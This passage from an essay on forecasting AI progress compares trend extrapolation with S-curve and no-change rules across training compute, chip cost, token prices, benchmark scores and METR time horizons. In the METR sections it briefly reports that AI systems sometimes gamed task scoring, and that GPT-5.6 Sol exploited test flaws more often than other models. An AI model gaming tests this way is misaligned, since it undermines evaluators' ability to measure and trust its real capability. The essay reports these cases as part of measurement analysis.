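| All notable models (3.2-fold) | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| No change | +6.1 | +7.3 | +10.7 |

This time trend extrapolation clearly beat the no-change forecast, even at the 2018 rate. The broadest sample gave the best forecast at every date, and the five-year record OpenAI had used gave the worst of the three trend forecasts. The test slightly favors the two middle rows because Epoch AI compiled many of the compute estimates after 2020.

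In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold annual growth as the baseline for future training compute. Extending that rate from Gemini Ultra, the largest model at the time, gives between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 falls within that range.

That close match is partly luck. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 90 percent ranges for its compute figures that run from a factor of 3 either way, when developers report the details, to a factor of 31 when they do not. GPT-4 is in the widest class, so its range extends about five doublings either way. Errors of one or two doublings in the table are therefore too small to rank the rules with any confidence, but errors of 15 doublings are large enough.

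Most of the recent growth in training compute comes from higher spending. According to *Trends in AI*, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys is rising 1.49-fold. Together these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the growth in compute, with spending accounting for about three quarters of the doublings. Extrapolating training compute therefore mostly means assuming that developers will remain willing to spend more. Some of the spending has paid for longer training runs, to which Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

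### Chips and the end of Moore's law

Moore's law was also first based on a steep trend over a short period. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

The slower rate of one doubling every two years lasted. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, which is 26.4 doublings in 52 years. A two-year doubling time matches this to within half a doubling, while a forecast of yearly doubling from 1971 would have been about 26 doublings too high. People who use Moore's law still disagree about its doubling time. OpenAI's 2018 post originally gave it as 18 months, and OpenAI later changed this to two years. The research group AI Impacts preserved the original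 wording.

Experts have been predicting the end of the law for decades:

- **1999:** Paul Packan, an Intel engineer, wrote in *Science* that there were no known solutions to several obstacles to shrinking transistors further.
- **2005:** Moore expected the industry to reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years.
- **2012:** The physicist Michio Kaku expected the law to collapse in about ten years.
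- **2015:** Moore saw the law dying within the next decade or so. In the same year Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's two-year cycle had stretched to about two and a half.
- **2022:** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead.

These predictions were more accurate for some parts of Moore's law than others. Clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. The number of transistors on a single piece of silicon kept growing, but more slowly. Nvidia's main data-centre chip went from 21 billion transistors in 2017 to 104 billion in 2024, doubling every three years. Nvidia's Blackwell processor joins two such pieces in one package, which kept the count per processor close to doubling every two years. Krzanich's prediction of a slowdown has therefore been more accurate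 than Kaku's prediction of a collapse.

Computation per dollar matters most for AI, and it has kept improving. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The gains were uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A forecaster could have reported a plateau by measuring in the summer of 2024, or a boom by measuring only the following two years.

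### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI tracked the price of using AI by choosing a test score and finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Across six tests, the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest falls would persist, because they were all recent.

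The price decline of about 900-fold a year is an example of a steep trend fitted to a short record, in this case seven months. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53 percent on the science questions and cost $7.50 per million tokens. By December, a small model called Phi 4 matched that score for $0.12 per million tokens. Another year at the fitted rate would have brought the price to about a hundredth of a cent.

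There is reason to expect such price declines to slow. At first, only the most expensive models reach a given score, and the price of reaching it drops sharply as smaller models catch up. Once the cheapest models reach it, that price can fall only as fast as theirs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. Epoch AI's data on an older milestone fit this account. The price of matching GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test halved about every three months between late 2021 and July 2023, and about every five months between then and October 2024.

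Extending an early rate could go wrong in both directions:

- Between November 2022 and March 2023 the price of matching GPT-3.5 on the general-knowledge test fell from $20 to $2. Continuing at that speed, it would have reached two millionths of a dollar by October 2024. The real price was $0.07, about 15 doublings higher.
- GPT-4's score on the same test cost $37.50 in March 2023 and $15 that November. Continuing at that speed, it would have cost about $2.60 in February 2025. The real price was $0.18, almost four doublings lower.

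The rate at which AI gets cheaper also differs between tasks, so any single rate a forecaster quotes depends on the task chosen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder set.

Prices have kept falling since these studies began, though perhaps more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score was still dropping very fast in late 2025. In Du's data, which run into 2026, token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or one halving every eight months. That figure doesn't account for differences in model ability, so it understates how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

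### Why spending rises while prices fall

The cost of a task to the user is the price per token times the number of tokens used. Newer models use more tokens because they reason at length before answering. If the price per token falls tenfold and a model uses thirty times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced tests has come only from more expensive models, so the newest capabilities can become more expensive while every older level of capability gets cheaper.

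Total spending has risen steeply even as prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing capacity, which could slow or temporarily reverse the fall in prices. A forecast that "AI will get cheaper" therefore needs to specify whether it means the price per token, the cost of a fixed level of ability or total spending.

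### Short records and steep slopes

Developers' efficiency shows most plainly how the length of a record affects its slope. OpenAI measured how much less compute it took, as methods improved, to train a model to a fixed standard:

| Standard | Period | Compute needed | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ResNet-50) | Several years | | 17 months |
| English–French translation | 3 years | 61 times less | 6 months |
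| Playing Go | 1 year | 8 times less | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota 2 | 3 months | 5 times less | 1.3 months |

Progress looks faster when measured over shorter periods. Differences between fields may explain some of this, but people usually measure a short period because a large jump has just happened in it, so the jump accounts for most of the progress they measure. Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories gave better forecasts of technology costs is consistent with this.

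Sales of AI chips followed the pattern too. Measured by computing power, quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecast for autumn 2026 that extended the 2023 rate would have been about 3.4 doublings too high.

Fast growth does not always slow. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's figure is now 3.5-fold. If the two are comparable, a forecast that extended the 2024 rate would be too low by more than a factor of two by late 2026. None of these curves has had a lasting plateau or reversal. Training compute, computation per dollar and the price of a given ability have each kept moving in the same direction at roughly exponential rates, and mean reversion has been right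 about them only in that unusually fast growth has slowed.

Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month, a rate that would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would multiply it by 3.3 in a year. The capacity trend is slower and has held for longer, and judging by the earlier curves, it is much safer to extrapolate.

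## Benchmark scores and METR's time horizon

Forecasters cannot measure an AI system's ability directly, so they rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and on the share that a system gets right. That share cannot exceed 100 percent, so a benchmark score cannot rise in a straight line for long. If a score rose from 27 to 50 to 73 percent in three successive years, a straight line would put it at 96 percent the next year and 119 percent the year after.

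Real scores bend before they get there. Suppose a system's ability rises by one unit every year, and its score depends only on how far that ability lies above or below the difficulty of the test. The score then traces an S-curve:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | +1 | 73% |
| 5 | +2 | 88% |
| 6 | +3 | 95% |
| 7 | +4 | 98% |

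Extending the 15-point gain between years 1 and 2 gives 57 percent for year 4, which is 16 points too low. Extending the 23-point gain between years 3 and 4 gives 96 percent for year 5, which is 8 points too high. By year 7 the yearly gain is down to 3 points, and anyone who saw only the scores would report a plateau. Ability rose by the same amount every year, so the scores flattened because the benchmark saturated.

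### Log-odds and joined tests

The simplest remedy is to convert the score to log-odds before drawing the line:

*log-odds = ln(share right / share wrong)*

In the example, the log-odds equal the middle column, so they rise in a straight line. The conversion to log-odds stretches both ends of the percentage scale. A rise from 95 to 98 percent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 73 percent, because it cuts the share of wrong answers by more than half, from 5 to 2 percent.

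Log-odds help only while the score still responds to ability. If 4 percent of the questions have faulty answer keys, a perfect system scores 96 percent, which is log-odds of about 3.2. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so every system that can only guess has log-odds of about −1.1.

Most benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, so a long record of progress has to combine many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

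*score = σ(α · (C − D))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a share of right answers. Results from models that took both an easy test and a hard one put the two tests on the same scale. Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit using WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the odds of a right answer on WinoGrande by about 1.7.

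Although the fit uses no dates, the best models rise along a fairly straight line when plotted by release date. Ho and colleagues estimate the slope at 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), and 0.55 units is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They also ran a hindcast, in which a straight line fitted to the data available in September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that cutoff as the hardest case for the line, because the first reasoning models arrived immediately afterwards. A search for a change of slope found one in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, the same search found a change 38 percent of the time in simulated data with no acceleration, which weakens the evidence that progress sped up.

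A joined scale still has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI has this property, so the shape of a curve depends partly on the choice of axis. The objection applies equally to both priors, since "growth will slow" also depends on the unit. It matters less for forecasts of observable events, such as the date when a model will pass a given test, because rescaling the axis does not change the date.

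### Tasks that score zero

A test that every system fails is as uninformative as one that every system passes. If a model fails all of 100 tasks, its true success rate could be anything up to about 3 percent, and a series of zero scores gives no trend to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues think this problem has led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks on their own scale, because few models have yet done well on them.

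Ege Erdil made this a general argument against extrapolation in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He wrote that people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better version of current AI. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over tasks that a programmer could fully specify. In the late 2010s, when the leading systems were good at classification, economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and image generation.

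Erdil's alternative starts from the difficulty of a task and ignores current scores. The human brain can learn any human cognitive skill with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over a childhood and youth. Developers already train with that much compute, so they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumed that finding one would take more compute than has already been spent on AI, which is 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and at most 10⁴⁵, an upper limit he based on evolution. He treated every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. A thousandfold increase in cumulative compute by 2030 would cover three of those orders of magnitude, which gives about a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halved that to 10 percent to allow for mistakes in the model.

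That answer depends mostly on the assumed upper limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same three orders of magnitude would give a chance of about 40 percent. Nobody can test the method against past data for a skill that no machine has learned yet. The argument is much stronger as a criticism of extrapolation than as a replacement for it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR replaced the percentage with a unit that has no upper limit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, on the grounds that AI systems seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. The procedure has five steps:

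1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no usable human times, an expert estimates the length.
3. Each AI system attempts every task several times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cases in which the system gamed the scoring.
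4. METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The system's METR time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve in step 4 has the same S-shape as a benchmark score. A March 2026 research note from METR gives it as

*chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the METR time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system has an even chance on a one-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour task. With β at 0.5, the 80 percent point drops to under 4 minutes. Real curves are shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours, but at 80 percent reliability the figure was little more than an hour.

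METR uses release dates only after these steps, to plot the results against time. The method could just as easily have produced a flat or falling line, so the straight line on a logarithmic scale is an empirical finding.

A METR time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a system has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary widely by field. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the original paper, wrote for METR that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times lower.

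### A hindcast from February 2025

When a March 2025 METR paper reported that time horizons were doubling every seven months, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, which had a METR time horizon of 56 minutes. A year later, Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes. The table scores four forecasting rules that a reader of the paper could have applied.

| Rule, starting from 56 minutes | Forecast for February 2026 | Error in doublings |
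|---|---|---|
| No change | 56 minutes | +3.7 |
| Damped trend (seven-month doubling, φ = 0.8 a year) | 2.4 hours | +2.3 |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every seven months) | 3.1 hours | +2.0 |
| Trend in 2024 (doubling every four months) | 7.5 hours | +0.7 |

The long-run trend underestimated Opus 4.6's time horizon by two doublings, which put the model about 14 months ahead of schedule. Every more cautious forecast was even less accurate. The most accurate one extrapolated the shortest record, a possible speed-up in 2024 that the paper mentioned as an alternative. It worked because the speed-up was real and lasted. OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute failed because it extended a short, steep stretch, so neither long nor short records are always the better guide.

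Even so, forecasts of the steepest plausible growth could be too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that AI would reach a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes that month, 1.8 doublings lower. Greenblatt found that growth had still accelerated, with the doubling time falling from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

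The two-doubling miss depends on METR's uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve fitting. The software penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the results for the strongest models. The correction on 3 March 2026 lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and brought Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is 0.8 doublings above the forecast, so the forecast was too low, but the size of the miss is not well known.

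METR's research note tried other reasonable choices. Leaving out tasks with public solutions lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the miss 1.2 doublings. Other curve shapes lowered it by up to 35 percent, and correcting for noise in the human times might lower it by about 30 percent, though that figure is very uncertain. Applied together at full strength, the three changes would remove almost the whole miss. METR thinks the estimates from reasonable choices generally stay within the published interval.

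METR's curve fit has become sensitive to results on very short tasks. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The change of task suite in January 2026 explains little of the forecast's error. METR increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 minutes on the new suite instead of 56, so a forecast from the new figure is still 1.9 doublings too low. Opus 4.6 has no score on the old suite, but other models' scores suggest the size of the effect. The change raised the score of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model with scores on both suites, by 0.15 doublings,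 and that of GPT-5 by 0.6.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest METR time horizon, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra could not tell whether the faster recent pace would last, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

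Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She no longer found it plausible that AI systems would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, at least two doublings above the old median. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks than to its 12-hour time horizon, which she did not take literally. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably.

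In the post, on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also argued that the measure might start to grow faster than exponentially. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a month-long project splits into pieces fairly well, and most year-long projects consist of many shorter ones. If so, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any length by dividing them up. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

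Her January forecast is a good example of a careful person mixing the two priors. She started from the long-run trend, allowed a little for the recent acceleration and set a range less than one and a half doublings wide. By then, progress had been faster than the long-run trend for a year, and one new model was enough to show that her range was too narrow.

### The end of the scale

METR's time horizon has no upper limit, but METR needs enough long tasks to measure it. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the plot on 8 May 2026, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours and warned against using measurements above that level for extrapolation.

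This is the same saturation problem that benchmark scores have. People had also completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR compared estimates with measured times, 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because their lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the results of the models that solve them.

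Kwa considers the paper's main results to be the slope and one extrapolation, which put a one-month METR time horizon (167 working hours) in 2030. When METR tested Mythos in March 2026, the time horizon was 16 hours, 3.4 doublings short of one month. If growth had then returned to its old rate of doubling every seven months, AI would reach one month in early 2028. The original forecast would still be about two years too late, because the gains from the fast period would remain.

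Cotra's forecasts of 24 hours and 100 hours were also outside the range the suite could measure, so nobody could have scored either with the tasks METR had in May. She expected METR to struggle to build longer tasks in time.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

METR's plot spaces every doubling of the time horizon equally, but Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are much easier for AI than others. They estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from which of 26 AI systems solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans need. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Their estimates predicted results on held-out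 tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 scoring measures they used.

The effect on a trend line follows from simple arithmetic. If ability rises by *a* units of difficulty a year, and each doubling of task length adds *s* units, then

*doublings per year = a / s*

With *a* = 3 and *s* = 1, the METR time horizon doubles three times a year. At the same rate of underlying progress, it doubles six times a year where *s* is 0.5 and one and a half times where *s* is 2. Models with METR time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, therefore needed less underlying progress to cross that range than the plot suggests.

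The timing of the acceleration since 2024 does not match this flat stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, so all the growth in the hindcast took place where the relation is close to linear. The easy doublings between 2 and 30 minutes therefore cannot explain the two-doubling undershoot over that year.

They also found that the straight line remains after the correction if it is read as a trend in ability. When they plotted their estimates of each system's ability directly, after rescaling, the points almost coincided with METR's published figures. METR's line may therefore record steadily rising ability well, and task length less well. For a forecaster, this is mildly reassuring about the past trend, but it leaves two separate questions about the future: whether ability will keep rising, and how much extra task length each gain in ability will bring.

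Nobody knows the answer to the second question for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the straight line, and the curve could flatten or steepen. Cotra's argument about dividing up long projects implies that it will flatten, in which case METR's time horizon would rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. Kwa notes that timelines based on the time horizon are extremely sensitive to the curve's shape. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

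### What METR has published since May 2026

METR resumed the series on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended work. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which counts against forecasts that the curve would flatten in the summer of 2026.

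Results were different on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on work that a program can check, chiefly coding and mathematics, but such training is much harder where success is vague or slow to confirm. This is consistent with an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, in which the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's trend is therefore a better guide to checkable work than to research judgement, where it has hardly been tested.

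Later work has strengthened confidence in the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the METR time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

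Errors that grow with task length change the slope of the trend line, and they matter more over short periods. The record since 2019 spans roughly 13 doublings, so a one-doubling error at the top end changes the slope by about 8 percent. The year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains only 3.7 doublings, so the same error would change its slope by more than a quarter. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility.

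Company data are the most direct challenge to extending METR's trend to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI with METR time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 percent success, the inferred time horizon for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes, or 133 times lower. If that ratio stayed constant, the growth rate would be unaffected, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

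That comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The index may be a poor substitute for a direct METR measurement, and Anthropic, whose models may be well ahead, has not published comparable data. Some of the tasks staff give AI may also be impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible, no system could reach 80 percent success, and the internal figure would stay near zero however much ability improved.

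## S-curves and how long a trend should be expected to last

Exponential growth cannot continue forever. If the world's population of eight billion grew by 1 percent a year, people would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe within about 16,000 years. Forecasters who expect AI progress to level off often start from this premise, but those who extrapolate accept it too. If the METR time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow from Claude Mythos's 16 hours to a working month in about two years and to a forty-year career in about seven. Forecasters cannot tell from the premise alone whether growth will end next month or after the horizon has passed both lengths.

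### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The usual S-curve is the logistic curve,

*y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r·(t − t₀)))*

where *L* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate at the start and *t₀* is the date of the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Well before *t₀*, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to

*y(t) ≈ L · e^(−r·t₀) · e^(r·t)*

which is a plain exponential. The ceiling and the inflection date appear only in the product *L · e^(−r·t₀)*. If the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, that product stays the same, and so does the early part of the curve. Early data can therefore pin down the growth rate, but they cannot tell a low ceiling that is close from a high one that is far off.

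If the pure exponential would have reached *E*, the logistic curve with ceiling *L* gives *E* / (1 + *E*/*L*). The table applies this formula to a METR time horizon under two ceilings.

| No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 59 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 8 hours | 7.4 hours | 4 hours |
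| 16 hours | 13.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 64 hours | 39 hours | 7.1 hours |

The curve with the 8-hour ceiling reaches its inflection point at 4 hours, when the exponential is at 8 hours. That gap is one doubling, and METR's error bars also extend one doubling in each direction, so one new score cannot show whether the curve has passed its inflection point.

An S-curve is much easier to forecast when its ceiling is already known. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on why S-curve forecasts disappoint, cites a rule of thumb that prediction becomes reliable once the quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Forecasters can use this rule for an epidemic, because the number of people infected cannot exceed the population. Nobody knows a comparable limit for the METR time horizon, so forecasters can't tell whether it has passed the one-third mark.

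Growth can also slow in ways that don't follow the logistic formula. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay on LessWrong, compares curves that start at the same level and growth rate but have different damping terms, which set how strongly growth slows as the level rises. The logistic curve levels off at 1. Others level off at 0.5, two thirds and 2, and one with no damping never levels off. A forecaster has to guess both the form and the size of the damping, because the early data contain almost no information about either.

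The ceiling is easier to estimate once the inflection point has clearly passed. *Sigmoids behaving badly* explains that if the damping is symmetric, the later part of the curve mirrors the earlier part and the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point. Without symmetry the factor changes, though not by much in the LessWrong examples, where the inflection point falls between 44 and 58 percent of the ceiling.

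Epidemics offer the best practical test of whether a turning point can be forecast, because they follow S-curves and health agencies count cases closely. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) found that nobody can calculate with certainty when an epidemic will turn until it has turned, even with error-free simulated data, and that larger data sets did not necessarily help. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of the final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point.

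The Zika study also got around the problem by using knowledge of mosquito biology, which curve fitting could not have provided. Mosquito numbers in Brazil drop to a low level from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. With a turning point assumed on that basis, the estimates of the final size converged as more data came in.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the METR time horizons of 15 frontier models. They say METR had found that such fits put the inflection point far in the future. With about another year of data, their fit put it on 6 June 2025, which had already passed. We should expect jumps of that size from the algebra, since the last few points determine the ceiling.

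Ge and colleagues reported mean squared errors of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR's error bars for a model with a two-hour time horizon run from roughly one hour to four. A curve that passes within five minutes of such uncertain scores is partly fitting their noise. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their models have more parameters and that they evaluated every model on the data used to fit it.

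The fit can be checked against models already released. A logistic curve's growth rate falls throughout and is half its initial value at the inflection point, so the doubling time should have roughly doubled by June 2025. In Ryan Greenblatt's estimates from August 2025, it shortened instead. The curve could still fit well because early models hardly affect a total error measured in minutes.

A logistic fit also implies a ceiling at twice the level of the inflection point. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong listed the METR time horizons of the leading models around that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. If the inflection point came in June, between these two values, the ceiling is between 3 hours 4 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes. The table compares the higher ceiling with the scores of four later models.

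| Model | METR published | METR time horizon | 95 percent interval | Doublings above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20 hours | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (corrected in March) | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | At least 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.6 |

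METR published the Opus 4.5 score two months before the paper came out, but the model was not among the 15. The score's interval extends well below the ceiling, so that score alone could not have refuted the curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, gave further reason to doubt the ceiling. It raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, which is about the ceiling that the older figures implied for all future models.

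For each of the last three models in the table, even the lower end of the interval is above the ceiling. The individual scores are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's score to about 8 or 20 hours. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the score to about 7 hours. Even 7 hours is nearly double the highest plausible ceiling from the fit.

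GPT-5.6 Sol is the least certain case. METR (2026) found that it exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model evaluated in the same setup. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, but all three are incompatible with a ceiling below four hours.

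The S-curve was favoured for its low squared error on the 15 models, but Opus 4.6 is about 500 minutes above the curve's ceiling. Adding Opus 4.6 without refitting would raise the mean squared error from 27 to more than 15,000, and refitting would just move the ceiling up.

METR's line was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original score in August 2025 gives about 4.1 hours for February 2026, 1.5 doublings below Opus 4.6. The S-curve missed by only slightly more. A forecaster using METR's line could explain the miss by a faster pace, but the S-curve had a limit that models were never supposed to pass.

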